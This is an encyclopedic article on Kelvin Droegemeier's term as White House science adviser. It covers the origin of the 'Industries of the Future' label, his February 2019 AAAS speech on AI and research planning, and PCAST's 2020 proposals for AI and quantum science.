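# Kelvin Droegemeier's speeches on AI as an "Industry of the Future"

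## Droegemeier's office and the origin of the label

Kelvin Droegemeier is an American meteorologist who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, from January 2019 to January 2021. In speeches, interviews and testimony, he presented artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum information science, the use of quantum physics to compute, communicate and measure, as foundations of American leadership. He called them "Industries of the Future", the first Trump administration's label for a short list of technologies it favoured. In February 2019 the list had four entries: AI, advanced manufacturing, quantum information science and 5G, the fifth generation of wireless networks. By January 2020 the administration had added biotechnology. Droegemeier did not invent the label, and White House staff were already working from the list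 of four before he arrived.

### Career and appointment

Droegemeier studied meteorology at the University of Oklahoma and wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois in 1985 on computer simulations of the air that rushes out of thunderstorms. He joined the Oklahoma faculty that year and taught there for more than three decades. He specialized in predicting severe storms, which depends on good radar and very large computers. He co-founded two research centres with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research in American universities. The first, in 1989, worked on storm prediction, and the second, in 2003, on new ways of observing the atmosphere. ASME, a society of mechanical engineers, described him in *Dr. Kelvin Droegemeier is Confirmed as Director of White House Office* as a meteorologist with strong ties to the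 NSF.

Droegemeier served on the National Science Board, which governs the NSF, for twelve years from 2004, under George W. Bush and then Barack Obama, and was its vice chairman for the last four. He was the University of Oklahoma's vice president for research from 2009 to 2018, and in 2017 he also became the state's secretary of science and technology. So he came to Washington as a research administrator and a heavy user of computers, not as a specialist in AI or quantum physics.

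Accounts of when Droegemeier started differ because he took up the post in stages. Trump nominated him in August 2018, and the Senate confirmed him by voice vote on 2 January 2019, just before the 115th Congress ended, as Eos reported in *White House Science Adviser Seat Filled After 2 Years*. He took office on 11 January. Vice President Mike Pence swore him in at a ceremony on 11 February, and OSTP welcomed him "(officially)" in a tweet that *Droegemeier Officially Sworn In As OSTP Director* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2019) reprinted. He gave his first speech as director four days later, to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS).

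The post had been empty since Trump's inauguration in January 2017, a period Kramer (2019) called a "two-year rudderless stretch" in *A new member of the science adviser fraternity*. Droegemeier did not accept the description. In an April 2019 interview with the American Institute of Physics' policy news service (*Transcript of FYI phone interview with Kelvin Droegemeier on 4/19/2019*, 2019), he recalled articles from 2017 that asked whether the lights were on at OSTP, and said they had been. He said he had had to learn about 80 or more projects already under way while preparing for his Senate hearing.

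Droegemeier gave Michael Kratsios credit for running the office in those years. Kratsios had been chief of staff to the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel. Worth, in *Trump's Top Tech Advisor Aims to Keep US Innovative*, described him as the leader of Trump's national technology policy, with the title of deputy assistant to the president. In May 2018 Kratsios hosted a White House summit on AI for corporate leaders. O'Brien observed in *White House hosts AI summit* (2018) that Trump himself had said little or nothing about AI by then. The list of favoured technologies took shape while Kratsios, not Droegemeier, was speaking for OSTP.

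### What the director could decide

Congress created OSTP in 1976, three years after Richard Nixon abolished an earlier White House science office. By law, the director advises the president on the science relevant to decisions, judges the quality of the federal research effort, and helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's spending plan, review all agencies' research budgets. The director has no direct authority over the agencies or OMB, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019).

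The same analysts divided research budgeting into four steps. OSTP and OMB set priorities together, the agencies write proposals, the agencies negotiate with OMB, and the president and the OMB director decide. Congress may then change or reject the result. OSTP therefore has its clearest influence at the first step, through a yearly memorandum it signs with OMB. Droegemeier could put AI at the top of that memorandum and argue publicly for AI funding, but he could not award the funding himself.

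Trump did not make Droegemeier an "assistant to the president," a rank that can bring closer access and that Bill Clinton and Obama each gave their OSTP director. OSTP told the Congressional Research Service that Droegemeier still carried out two duties that go with the rank: managing the council through which agencies coordinate their research, and co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts.

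OSTP had 58 staff at the end of April 2019, including 23 on loan from other agencies, and Congress gave it about $5.5 million a year. Droegemeier presented these limits as a strength, telling interviewers from the AIP that the office was a convener whose job was to bring agencies, companies and universities together. Much of what he later proposed for AI also involved bringing such groups together, which suited an office with little money and no power to give orders.

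Droegemeier often drew his arguments from *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a July 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the government's wartime research office. President Franklin Roosevelt had asked Bush in November 1944 how the country could use its war research in peacetime. Bush argued that the nation's health, prosperity and security all depended on new scientific knowledge, and that the federal government should pay for the basic research that produces it, above all in universities. Congress founded the NSF five years after the report. The Congressional Research Service reported in the 2020 update of its study *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* that experts widely regard Bush's report as the foundation of current American science policy. Droegemeier had spent his career inside the system that Bush proposed. But Bush was arguing for research whose uses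 nobody could yet foresee, and his argument does not obviously support a list of chosen industries.

### Where the label came from

Politicians and officials had long used the phrase for quite different things. In 1993 the Department of Energy gave the name "Industries of the Future" to aluminium, chemicals, forest products, glass, metalcasting, petroleum refining and steel. It chose them because they used a lot of energy and produced a lot of waste, according to the National Research Council's *Industrial Technology Assessments*. In a radio address in October 2010, Obama wanted tax breaks for people who helped America lead in "the industries of the future, like clean energy" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2010). Alec Ross, who had advised Hillary Clinton on innovation at the State Department, used the phrase as the title of a 2016 book, whose main subjects were robotics, genomics and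 big data, according to Kirkus Reviews. The Trump White House added a fixed list of industries, with policy attached to each.

The technologies were federal research priorities before they were called industries of the future. On 31 July 2018, the day the White House announced its choice of Droegemeier, Kratsios signed that year's research priorities memorandum for OSTP. *FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2018) told agencies to favour AI, quantum information science, 5G and advanced manufacturing, but it did not call them industries of the future or single them out. Its eight priority areas also covered space, energy, medicine, agriculture and defence, and its opening paragraphs listed biotechnology and space commercialization with AI as technologies in which America would lead.

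By December 2018 the list had narrowed to AI, quantum computing, advanced manufacturing and 5G, and the White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Qualcomm to discuss how to secure American dominance in those four fields. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter and adviser, helped arrange the meeting, according to Fox Business' *Tech execs at White House field ideas for US dominance*. Kratsios named the same fields in front of reporters at a business event on the day of the meeting, where he spoke of American industry and "leadership of the future", according to MeriTalk's *White House Official Calls Tech Meeting 'Great Listening Session'*. Droegemeier was still waiting for the Senate to vote.

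The label comes from Trump's State of the Union address on 5 February 2019, in which he asked Congress for an infrastructure law that would include "investments in the cutting edge industries of the future". He did not name the industries, but OSTP did within hours. Its staff posted messages on Twitter during the speech connecting the phrase with quantum computing, AI and 5G, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Ties Trump's SOTU Remarks to Quantum, AI, 5G*. Kratsios issued a statement naming all four technologies, which Crown Castle quoted in *Trump Pledges Investment But Is Silent on Key Tech Issues*. The next day a White House official promised "executive action" on the four in the coming weeks, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House to take action on 5G, AI*.

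The formal list followed on 7 February 2019 in a White House fact sheet, *America Will Dominate the Industries of the Future*, which made a short case for each technology. It said that AI was changing how Americans diagnose illness, grow food, manage money and travel, and that new manufacturing methods would raise productivity and support the defence industry. Quantum science, already used in GPS and medical scanners, would let computers solve much harder problems, and 5G would carry the data. The fact sheet also claimed that Trump had concentrated on these four technologies since his inauguration, which is hard to reconcile with the eight priority areas of the previous summer. The claim looks like a retrospective simplification. OSTP's review of the previous year, *Science & Technology Highlights in the Second Year of the Trump Administration*, similarly applied the new name to the subjects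 of White House meetings held in 2018.

Droegemeier had been in office for less than four weeks when Trump gave the address. He may well have contributed to the fact sheet, but the list of four technologies predated his confirmation. He spoke of the label as a shared term. When his AIP interviewers asked about 5G in April, he answered with the phrase "industries of the future, as we call it".

### The American AI Initiative

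AI was the first of the four to get the promised executive action. On 11 February 2019, the day Pence swore Droegemeier in, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which launched the American AI Initiative, the federal strategy for AI. In *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, the White House wrote that emerging technologies were creating the Industries of the Future, "none more so than artificial intelligence". This slightly changed the label's meaning, since four days earlier AI had been one of the industries rather than the technology doing the most to create them. Droegemeier's own case for AI as a foundation is closer to the later meaning.

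The order required agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority in their budgets and to report their planned AI spending each year to the directors of OMB and OSTP. They also had to look for government data and computing time that outside researchers could use. OMB had 180 days to write guidance for regulators, in coordination with the OSTP director and others, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had the same deadline to plan the government's part in technical standards. Trump also told agencies to favour AI in fellowships and training. A separate plan, which could be secret, was meant to protect the American lead in AI from foreign rivals.

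The order provided no new money. It directed agency heads to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", and the funding depended on what Congress appropriated. For its own purposes, the order defined artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", so it promoted the spending itself. That made it important to count the spending, which nobody had yet done publicly.

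Eleven months later Kratsios reported on progress to the Senate Commerce Committee. In his written testimony, *Industries of the Future* (Kratsios, 2020), he counted nearly $1 billion for AI research outside defence in the president's budget request for 2020. It was the first time the government had broken the sum down by agency. This made the budget more transparent, but without an earlier count the figure could not show growth, and it covered money requested rather than appropriated. NIST had published its standards plan in August 2019, about when it was due. The request for public views on government data, due in May, had gone out in July. The government had released draft guidance for regulators only two days before the hearing, five months after the final version was due. Three of Kratsios's five examples of important investments in AI research dated from 2018, before the initiative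 existed, including the largest, a $2 billion programme at the Pentagon's research agency.

### Kratsios's testimony and the fifth industry

By the time of that hearing, on 15 January 2020, the two men had distinct jobs. Trump had named Kratsios chief technology officer of the United States in 2019 and nominated him as OSTP's associate director for technology, and the Senate confirmed him in August. He was formally under Droegemeier, as the director's only Senate-confirmed deputy, but he kept the subjects he had handled since 2017. His testimony covered drones, radio spectrum, rural broadband and what he called "light-touch regulation". Droegemeier was responsible for all American research, from storms and oceans to the paperwork of university laboratories, and AI was one of his many themes. The label did not follow this division exactly, because advanced manufacturing belonged to OSTP's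 science staff. Kratsios later became OSTP director himself, and in 2025 Trump addressed a public letter to him on AI and quantum science, which the Benton Institute summarised in *A Letter to Michael Kratsios*.

Kratsios told the senators that OSTP had seen the importance of "what we call Industries of the Future" since the administration's earliest days. He then listed five, including biotechnology, which was new to the list but had been a priority all along under other headings. The first priorities memorandum Droegemeier signed, *Fiscal Year 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Droegemeier, 2019), dated 30 August 2019, had a chapter on Industries of the Future. That chapter grouped AI, quantum science and computing with communications networks and manufacturing, and also included self-driving vehicles and civil supersonic aircraft. The memorandum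 covered the "bioeconomy", meaning the part of the economy that rests on biological research, in a different chapter, alongside health.

In October Droegemeier and his staff held a White House summit on the bioeconomy for about 100 leaders from universities, scientific societies, companies and government, according to the American Society for Microbiology, whose chief executive attended (ASM, 2019). Kratsios also spoke there and promised faster approval for biotechnology products, GeekWire reported. Three months later biotechnology was on the list. The summit probably helped put it there, though the memorandum shows the administration already wanted more research in the field.

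In 2020, Schwarber, a policy analyst at the American Institute of Physics, introduced the phrase to readers as "a term the White House uses". Congress later adopted it and required the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to define it. OSTP (2022) sent Congress its full response under President Joe Biden, more than three years after Trump had used the phrase without saying which industries he meant.

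## The first speech to the AAAS, February 2019

Droegemeier gave his first speech as OSTP director on Friday 15 February 2019, to hundreds of people at the AAAS annual meeting in Washington. GeekWire reported that he asked them never to forget that he had come from their ranks. He then proposed a different way of planning American research, and used AI as an example of why the country needed one. In *White House Science Advisor Uses First Speech As An Opportunity To Praise*, an article for the popular science site IFLScience, McCall (2019) wrote that Droegemeier referred to AI, quantum information science and advanced manufacturing but spent most of his time on deregulation and private funding.

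### Three pillars for a second era

Droegemeier began by saying that there was "literally no better time in the history of this planet" to do science, and no better place than the United States. But he added that other countries were "nipping at our heels", and that in many respects Americans still thought about research as they had since the Second World War. He called the period since Vannevar Bush's 1945 report the first great bold era of American science. Higher education had expanded during that era and companies had become large funders of research, so he wanted a second era to draw on both, as well as on the federal government.

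Droegemeier concluded that a country with rivals close behind it should find out what it already had, and make better use of that, before spending more public money on research. He based the second era on three "pillars", which Thomas (2019) described most fully in *Droegemeier Outlines Agenda in First Speech as OSTP Director*.

Under the first pillar, the country would assess all its research every four years, regardless of who funded it, and compare itself with the rest of the world. Droegemeier likened this to weather forecasting, his own field, in which a computer must start from the current state of the atmosphere to predict the weather.

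The second was partnership between government, companies, universities and nonprofits, particularly in sharing data and facilities and in training workers. He also wanted to change intellectual property rules that hindered these partnerships.

The third pillar covered the places where people do research. Droegemeier promised to work against sexual harassment and to cut paperwork that he said wasted a few billion dollars a year. This pillar also included protecting American research from theft, which he called one of his top priorities. He named no country, Thomas noted, although the government was then tightening export controls and was mainly worried about China.

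The White House had published its list of four Industries of the Future eight days earlier, and Droegemeier mentioned all four. *New White House Science Head Bullish on Information Technology Research* (Hill, 2019), written by the chair of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, lists AI, quantum science, advanced manufacturing and 5G among Droegemeier's topics. But none of the main press accounts quotes him using the label or arguing that these technologies were the foundation of American leadership, a case he made later.

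### AI as the uncounted field

Droegemeier discussed AI under the first pillar, pointing out that it draws on computer science, applied mathematics, industrial engineering, psychology and ethics. This made it hard to say how much money went into AI or how many students and researchers worked on it, according to Thomas. GeekWire reported a wider question about how much demand there would be for AI in future and what the country could deploy to speed up progress. "The answer is that we don't really have a clue," Droegemeier said.

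Droegemeier proposed treating AI as a "thematic portfolio". Officials would review all the country's AI work together, across agencies, disciplines and sectors, before deciding where federal money would help most. He expected this to stretch the available dollars, reduce unnecessary duplication and greatly increase collaboration. He said a similar approach had helped Oklahoma make the most of its modest resources when he was the state's secretary of science and technology. *New White House Science Advisor Outlines His Goals at AAAS Annual Meeting* (Walter, 2019) quotes him as saying that the approach needed no "wholesale change" in how the government structures its budget.

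A portfolio only partly solves the problem he described, because someone must still decide what belongs in it, and that same difficulty made AI hard to count. A storm forecaster who uses machine learning might count as an AI researcher or as a meteorologist, and a psychologist who studies how people respond to automated advice is equally hard to classify. The total depends on the rule for classifying such people, and Droegemeier did not propose one. Trump's new executive order did not provide a usable rule either, because its definition of AI was circular.

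A second difficulty is that private companies do much of the country's AI work and have commercial reasons to keep their plans secret, and OSTP had no authority to make them report. Even a complete count could only inform the government's decision about its own spending. If the count showed that companies were spending heavily on AI, the government might cut its spending as redundant, or it might move the money to questions that companies neglect.

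A narrower version was feasible, and the government was already starting on it. The order required agencies to report their AI spending, which later answered part of Droegemeier's question about money, though only for AI.

The idea was also less new than the speech suggested. Rittenberg pointed out in *New White House science director, reports*, an article for SSTI, an organization that promotes technology-based economic development, that Congress had been encouraging the NSF to manage agency-wide projects as portfolios since at least the 2014 budget. The federal efforts on AI and quantum science were also starting with coordination across agencies. Two older programmes, on nanotechnology and on global environmental change, worked in a similar way, and Droegemeier did not say how his plan related to them. When AIP asked him two months later, he called both "really good examples of portfolios".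 He said his own would include companies and nonprofits, which was his main addition and the part of the research system that the government found hardest to count.

### The case for private money

Droegemeier told the audience that in 2015 the private sector funded more basic research than the federal government for the first time in American history. He said this happened because companies were free to be creative and explore new ideas, not because the government had stopped paying. The published quotations include no figures, and the claim's accuracy depends on whether "private sector" means companies alone or everyone outside the federal government, including universities and foundations that spend their own money.

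He illustrated the change with Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Back then "only our federal government could mount the response", he said, whereas today a private company might do it, perhaps even a startup. The comparison is fair for rockets, but the American response also included a new space agency and federal money for science education, and a company would have little reason to pay for science education.

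Droegemeier's most concrete proposal was for a network of what he provisionally called "alpha institutes". Leading researchers from companies, universities and government would work together at universities on very ambitious problems. Industry and nonprofits would provide most of the money, and simpler intellectual property rules would make it easier for them to take part. He wanted to revive the spirit of the great industrial laboratories such as Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. His examples of suitable problems, which did not include AI, were space exploration, climate change, eradicating disease and longer, healthier lives.

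Bell Labs is an awkward model for this because it belonged to AT&T, whose telephone monopoly brought steady profits and a good chance of using whatever the lab's scientists discovered. Companies in competitive markets have less reason to pay for research that may help their rivals, and easier licensing only partly solves that problem.

Rush Holt, the physicist and former Democratic congressman who ran the AAAS, called federal science funding "suboptimal" when he introduced Droegemeier. Droegemeier agreed that funding mattered but replied that the country had to "think about more than money", by which he meant research assets outside government. The remark came at a sensitive time, because the administration had twice asked Congress for large cuts to research. On the day of the speech, according to McCall, Trump signed a law that raised the budgets of several science agencies by about 5 per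 cent, after Congress rejected his proposal to cut them by about 8 per cent.

Andrew Rosenberg, who directed the Center for Science and Democracy at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, made the sharpest objection. He told McCall that industry funds a lot of good research, but mostly to turn basic findings into applications, and that it wants to own the results. He thought it dangerous to treat such money as a replacement for government funding. In Government Executive's *Trump Science Adviser Stresses the Benefits of Private Research Funding*, he also said that private money could not do the same job because "public funding is in the public interest".

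Droegemeier had not proposed a replacement. Eos quoted him describing basic, early-stage research as "something the government must always play a vital role in", so he and Rosenberg agreed on the principle. But a "vital role" can be large or small, and in the same sentence Droegemeier said that officials should now view federal research in light of what others were funding in the same areas. An administration that wanted to cut budgets could use that comparison as justification. Rosenberg's worry was a reasonable prediction of how officials might apply the speech, but it did not accurately describe what Droegemeier had said.

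Daniel Gerstein of the research institute RAND, a former homeland security official, took a middle position in *Who should fund US research and development?*, published in The Hill. He liked the assessment and the portfolios, and saw continuity with Bush in most of the speech. But he thought Droegemeier had left the government's role "largely unspoken". Gerstein argued that companies concentrate on later-stage work they can sell, so the government would still have to pay for the early stages of the next major technologies. He also argued that if the government hands technology development over to industry, it cannot expect to step in at the right moment to prevent dangerous outcomes.

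### "Bold era" or "golden era"

Accounts of the speech differ on whether Droegemeier called the new era "golden" or "bold". McCall quoted him as saying that America was entering "a second golden era in the endless frontier of science and technology". Bloomberg Law's *White House Science Adviser to Curb Harassment, Up Diversity* (2019), published that afternoon, has nearly the same wording but with "bold era". Eos, GeekWire, Thomas and Walter also have "bold", as does ASME's *White House Director of Science and Technology Policy Urges Stronger Collaboration*, which quotes a call for a "second bold era of America's endless frontier".

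The evidence strongly favours "bold". Six outlets reported "bold" and one reported "golden", and the two nearly identical quotations probably record a single sentence that one writer misheard. Droegemeier's budget memorandum of August 2019 also refers repeatedly to the "First Bold Era" and the "Second Bold Era", and GeekWire then described the second phrase as a favourite of his. The AAAS livestreamed the speech, and Hill linked to a 42-minute video of it, which would settle whether Droegemeier also said "golden" once.

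### Reception

Scientists generally liked Droegemeier and reserved judgment on his programme. Holt introduced him as a "solid scientist" with an accessible manner and hoped that his policy would be accessible too. He also asked Droegemeier to address harassment and bias in science, climate change, and research funding. Droegemeier spoke at length about harassment and briefly about funding. He suggested climate change as a problem for the alpha institutes but did not discuss the administration's policies on it. Afterwards Holt told GeekWire that it had been "a good talk". When asked about specific proposals such as the institutes, he said they were "just talk" at the moment.

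John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, predicted that Droegemeier would do a great job, but told Eos that he did not know what Droegemeier could achieve by "personal persuasion" of Trump. He thought OSTP could still do useful work by coordinating the agencies, even if its director had little access to the president. Rosina Bierbaum, a former acting director of OSTP, considered access more important. She said the administration had settled its lines of communication over two years, and Droegemeier would struggle to have a strong voice without a direct line to the president. She added that his scientific priorities would have to fit the president's initiatives. This favoured AI, on which Trump had just signed an order, over a general survey of research.

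Rosenberg was the most critical of the four. He was glad that a highly qualified scientist had the job but thought there "really wasn't very much in the speech". Droegemeier had said that he wanted to remove wasteful rules and keep the important ones. Rosenberg replied that a rule one person finds unnecessary may protect someone else's safety or the public's money. He also complained that Droegemeier had ignored what Rosenberg's organization counted as 80 attacks on science by the administration. Droegemeier took no questions at the event. Chemistry World's *White House science adviser's first speech leaves scientists with questions* described that as a departure from the usual practice.

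In the remarks that reporters quoted, these four talked about climate, regulation, funding and access to Trump, and none mentioned AI. Interest in AI came mostly from people with a professional stake in computing or technology policy. Hill was struck by how many of OSTP's activities involved information technology or could benefit from it, and offered his community's help. Gerstein listed AI and quantum computing among the fields of a global technology competition. Rivers (2019) put AI in the headline of a short item, *Kelvin Droegemeier*, for a site that covers federal executives. *OSTP Director Highlights Priorities in Remarks at AAAS Annual Meeting* (2019), the American Educational Research Association's summary for members, repeated the AI example without commenting on it. Droegemeier's claim that the country had no clue about its own AI effort, which might have alarmed people, caused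 hardly any discussion.

### What became of the stocktaking

In April 2019 Droegemeier revised the plan, telling AIP that the national assessment should probably happen about every seven years instead of every four. He said he had received a draft framework for it that day. The assessment would start from the National Science Board's existing statistics on science and engineering, add information from the other sectors, and lead to a forecast 20 or 30 years ahead. OSTP does not appear to have published it before Droegemeier left office. In their August memorandum, Vought and Droegemeier turned other parts of the speech into instructions, telling agencies to work with companies, universities and nonprofits, and to make research environments safer, more secure and less bureaucratic.

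Congress revived the idea of a review every four years in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. OSTP's *Quadrennial Science and Technology Review Report* (2024), which the office described as the first of its kind, gave that law as the reason for the review and did not trace the idea to Droegemeier. The review was smaller than he had wanted. It concentrated on federally funded research, worth about $97 billion in 2023, and its opening figures divided the money by agency instead of by theme. It illustrated each theme with selected examples rather than a complete list. Readers could not learn from it how much the whole country was spending on AI.

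In July 2026 Kratsios, by then director of OSTP, published the report *Science: A New Golden Age*. The White House announcement, *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery*, called it "the first comprehensive rethinking" of American science and technology since Bush. In February 2019 Woolley, in *Focus on the Future*, a letter to supporters of the advocacy group Research!America, had summarized Droegemeier's proposal as planning of a kind the country had not seen since Bush's *The Endless Frontier*. The White House's claim can still be true, because Droegemeier proposed a national review but did not complete one.

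Droegemeier does not appear in the announcement, in the report's two opening letters, from Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, and from Trump, or in the report's summary of its plans for reforming research funding. In his letter, Trump does credit his first term with the American AI Initiative and the National Quantum Initiative.

Several of Droegemeier's themes still reappear. Kratsios wrote that companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education combined, and that the government must adjust its contribution accordingly. He wanted less paperwork and closer links between sectors, and one section of the report is titled "A Portfolio-Based Approach". Droegemeier had used "portfolio" to mean an overview of everything the country was doing on a subject, whoever paid, but in his covering letter Kratsios used it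 to mean that each federal agency should choose its grants as a serious investor would and judge how well they performed. An agency can do that without knowing what anyone else is spending. The new research organizations he favoured, called X-Labs, also resemble the alpha institutes in bringing teams together on problems too large for one university laboratory, but Kratsios expected federal money to support them.

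## Talks to scientists, universities and advisers, 2019 to 2020

Droegemeier spoke often to scientists and university leaders after his first AAAS speech, but accounts of these talks seldom mention AI or quantum science, and for several events there is only a notice. The American Meteorological Society listed him as a speaker on 27 March 2019, but the programme entry, *Hon. Kelvin K. Droegemeier* (2019), contains only his biography. Thomas and Ambrose (2019), in *An Interview with OSTP Director Kelvin Droegemeier*, expected him at an AAAS policy forum on 2 May. AIP announced that he would join a panel on national security and open research at the AAAS meeting in Seattle in February 2020. These notices do not show whether he made the case for AI at any of the three events.

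One university audience did come to discuss quantum science, at a White House roundtable on 31 May 2019. Droegemeier's argument there would apply equally well to any other science. According to the White House's *WHQIS Academic Roundtable on Innovation in QIS* (2019), he praised basic research at colleges and universities as the source of American leadership and said that involving many kinds of institution would help people in every part of the country.

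He gave a public talk at Rice University in Houston on 12 November. Rice University's *White House science adviser Droegemeier visits Rice* (2019) lists his subjects as recent advances in science and technology and better coordination between government, industry and universities, but does not name a specific technology. After half a day at the National Institutes of Health in April, he told interviewers he had discussed how to protect research without casting suspicion on Chinese scientists.

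The best-documented talk was to the American Geophysical Union, a society of earth and space scientists, in San Francisco on 12 December 2019. *OSTP Values with Dr. Droegemeier* (Kornecki, 2019) reports that Droegemeier presented five research priorities, one of which, Industries of the Future, included AI and quantum computing. He called a different one, energy and the environment, his personal priority. He said about $600 billion was available for innovation across all sectors, but that people "don't know how to partner effectively". The rest of Kornecki's account is mostly about research environments and public trust in science.

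### American values and China's long view

Droegemeier explained his reasoning at greater length in interviews with AIP on 19 April 2019 and for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019) on 16 May. In both, he argued for American leadership in science as a whole, mentioning AI only in passing in the first and not at all in the second.

He told AIP that OSTP's role was to make sure America led the world in science and technology, though it could not lead in everything. He thought the country had succeeded because of its values. In April he used "values" broadly, to cover honest research, laboratories free of harassment and fewer pointless rules. In May he defined the values behind research more narrowly, as "freedom of creativity and discovery".

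In an interview with Physics Today, Droegemeier said that the Chinese planned for decades while Americans thought about the next budget. He hoped that his national assessment of research would correct this and show which earlier decisions had been wrong. When the interviewer objected that China's government can tell everyone what to do, Droegemeier replied that American freedom was far more powerful and that he "would take it any day over the system China has." The interviewer pointed out that he had just held China up as a model, and he conceded that he had brought up China.

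The two positions are compatible, because a government can plan its own spending 20 years ahead without telling researchers what to study. The claim about freedom is harder to assess, because the United States was also much richer than its rivals for most of the period he had in mind, and its record alone cannot show how much values contributed. Free inquiry matters most for discovery, and China's strength may lie elsewhere. In February 2020, Hussein Tawbi, a cancer researcher who joined PCAST that year, warned that China was outstripping the United States in experimental development, the stage that turns discoveries into products.

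Droegemeier left out two steps between his premises and a list of favoured technologies. First, if America cannot lead in everything, someone must choose the fields, and he gave neither interviewer a rule for choosing. Freedom of inquiry does not provide one, since it suggests letting researchers follow their own ideas. He had given a partial answer before his Senate confirmation, in *Response to Written Question Submitted by Chairman Thune to Dr. Kelvin Droegemeier*, where he called AI critical to national and economic security and quantum computing critical to the national interest. But one could say the same of energy or medicine. Second, the argument needs a reason to think that federal attention would make a difference in fields where companies were already investing heavily.

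In July 2019 Droegemeier told a House subcommittee, "I think that we are really the world leader in AI", and said the same of quantum computing, according to Nextgov's *White House Science Chief* (2019). He warned that the country still had to concentrate on the Industries of the Future. In February he had complained to the AAAS that nobody had any idea of the extent of the American AI effort. He was more confident in July than that complaint would justify, although leadership can be judged by results without counting the money. Edwards (2019), in *Kelvin Droegemeier Talks AI, STEM at House Subcommittee Hearing*, adds that he wanted more work on AI partnerships between government and companies.

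Droegemeier's response to China also included protecting research. He told AIP that every university president he had met called this a leading concern. He also wanted foreign students to keep coming, and said that the government must not discriminate against them or discourage them. Asked whether investigations were casting suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent, he replied that some of the thefts were real and that the country had to find a "balance point", which he did not specify. He was firmer in November 2019 about researchers who flouted the rules on disclosing foreign ties. He told PCAST "they're out", because breaking those rules was as bad as plagiarism or faking results.

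### 5G and weather satellites

The interviewers also asked about 5G, which was causing trouble in Droegemeier's own field, meteorology. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was auctioning radio frequencies for 5G, and weather satellites use some of the same bands. Some of these satellites measure faint natural signals from the atmosphere, which a transmitter on a nearby frequency can drown out. The heads of the Commerce Department and NASA had written to the FCC with concerns about interference.

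Droegemeier told AIP that 5G would be transformative, partly in ways that nobody yet understood, and gave driverless vehicles as an example. He described the dispute as "two competing national needs" and relied on the process for settling it, which involved the FCC, the State Department and the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. He said OSTP was "involved in conversations". A month later, Physics Today asked him to answer as a meteorologist. He said studies had shown that eliminating or massively reducing satellite data would profoundly affect forecasts, but he did not expect this to happen. He was "absolutely convinced" that the country would find a solution before a world radio conference that November, with the greatest benefit to taxpayers and the least disruption.

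This was a reasonable public position for an official whose office did not control the frequencies. Few people were better qualified than Droegemeier to suggest a limit on interference, but he did not say how much forecasters could tolerate, or which use should take priority if engineers could not accommodate both. Calling 5G an industry of the future shows that the government values it, but not how much forecasting accuracy the country should give up for it.

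### PCAST's plan for AI and quantum science

Before his confirmation, Droegemeier told senators that reviving PCAST would be one of his top priorities. Six of the first seven members came from companies, including IBM, Dow, HP and Bank of America. The seventh, Birgitta Whaley, was a quantum scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

At the council's first meeting, on 18 November 2019, Droegemeier said that only a year of the presidential term remained. He asked for quick, practical recommendations instead of the detailed reports earlier councils had written, according to Thomas (2019), in *PCAST Seeks Quick Ways to Drive 'Industries of the Future'*. The council's main task was a five-year plan for the Industries of the Future, and its other tasks concerned the scientific workforce and the federal laboratories. Chris Liddell, a White House deputy chief of staff, told members to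 combine existing plans rather than "reinvent the wheel". Droegemeier complained of a "lumbering, slow, cumbersome, bureaucratic framework" and said that other countries moved faster without one. Droegemeier, a meteorologist, suggested "prediction" as a theme to unite the five industries, but other members preferred themes such as sustainability.

By the second meeting, on 3 and 4 February 2020, the members had narrowed their initial focus to AI and quantum science. Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, led this part of the work and said that "these were considered the highest priority" (Nextgov, *Presidential Advisers Push for National Network to Support Quantum and AI Advancement*, 2020). Dozier, an interviewee in *PCAST reincarnation brings promise for US materials science community* (2020), called the choice predictable.

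Unlike the spring interviews, the meeting produced an argument for federal involvement. Kratsios asked what the government could provide that nobody else could, and answered that it could build the "initial backbone". Gil proposed a national network of quantum computers open to outside researchers, modelled on the government's supercomputing centres, and a secure quantum network comparable to ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. Droegemeier supported the idea at once. He recalled how NSFnet, the NSF's early computer network, and the agency's supercomputing centres had changed American science, and called the plan "eminently doable". He knew this example well from a career spent on large computers. It is a good argument for shared equipment that no single university or company would buy for everyone, but a weaker one for AI, because several companies already owned very large computers,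 although academics still needed access to them.

PCAST adopted its report by a unanimous voice vote on 30 June 2020. Schwarber (2020), in *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur 'Industries of the Future'*, and PCAST's June *Summary of the Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors* (2020) set out the main proposals:

- Federal spending on AI research outside defence should grow tenfold in ten years.
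- The NSF should set up at least one AI institute in every state, at a cost of about $1 billion over five years. It was then planning six.
- The government should spend $100 million a year for five years on quantum computing facilities open to researchers. It should also fund quantum "discovery institutes" to work on hard problems for 15 to 20 years.
- New "Industries of the Future Institutes" should each bring together between several hundred and a few thousand researchers from government, companies and universities. The first two would apply AI to manufacturing and to biotechnology.

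The minutes give the AI target as $1 billion a year, which must be a mistake. Spending was already $973 million, so a tenfold rise would bring it to nearly $10 billion, the figure VentureBeat reported.

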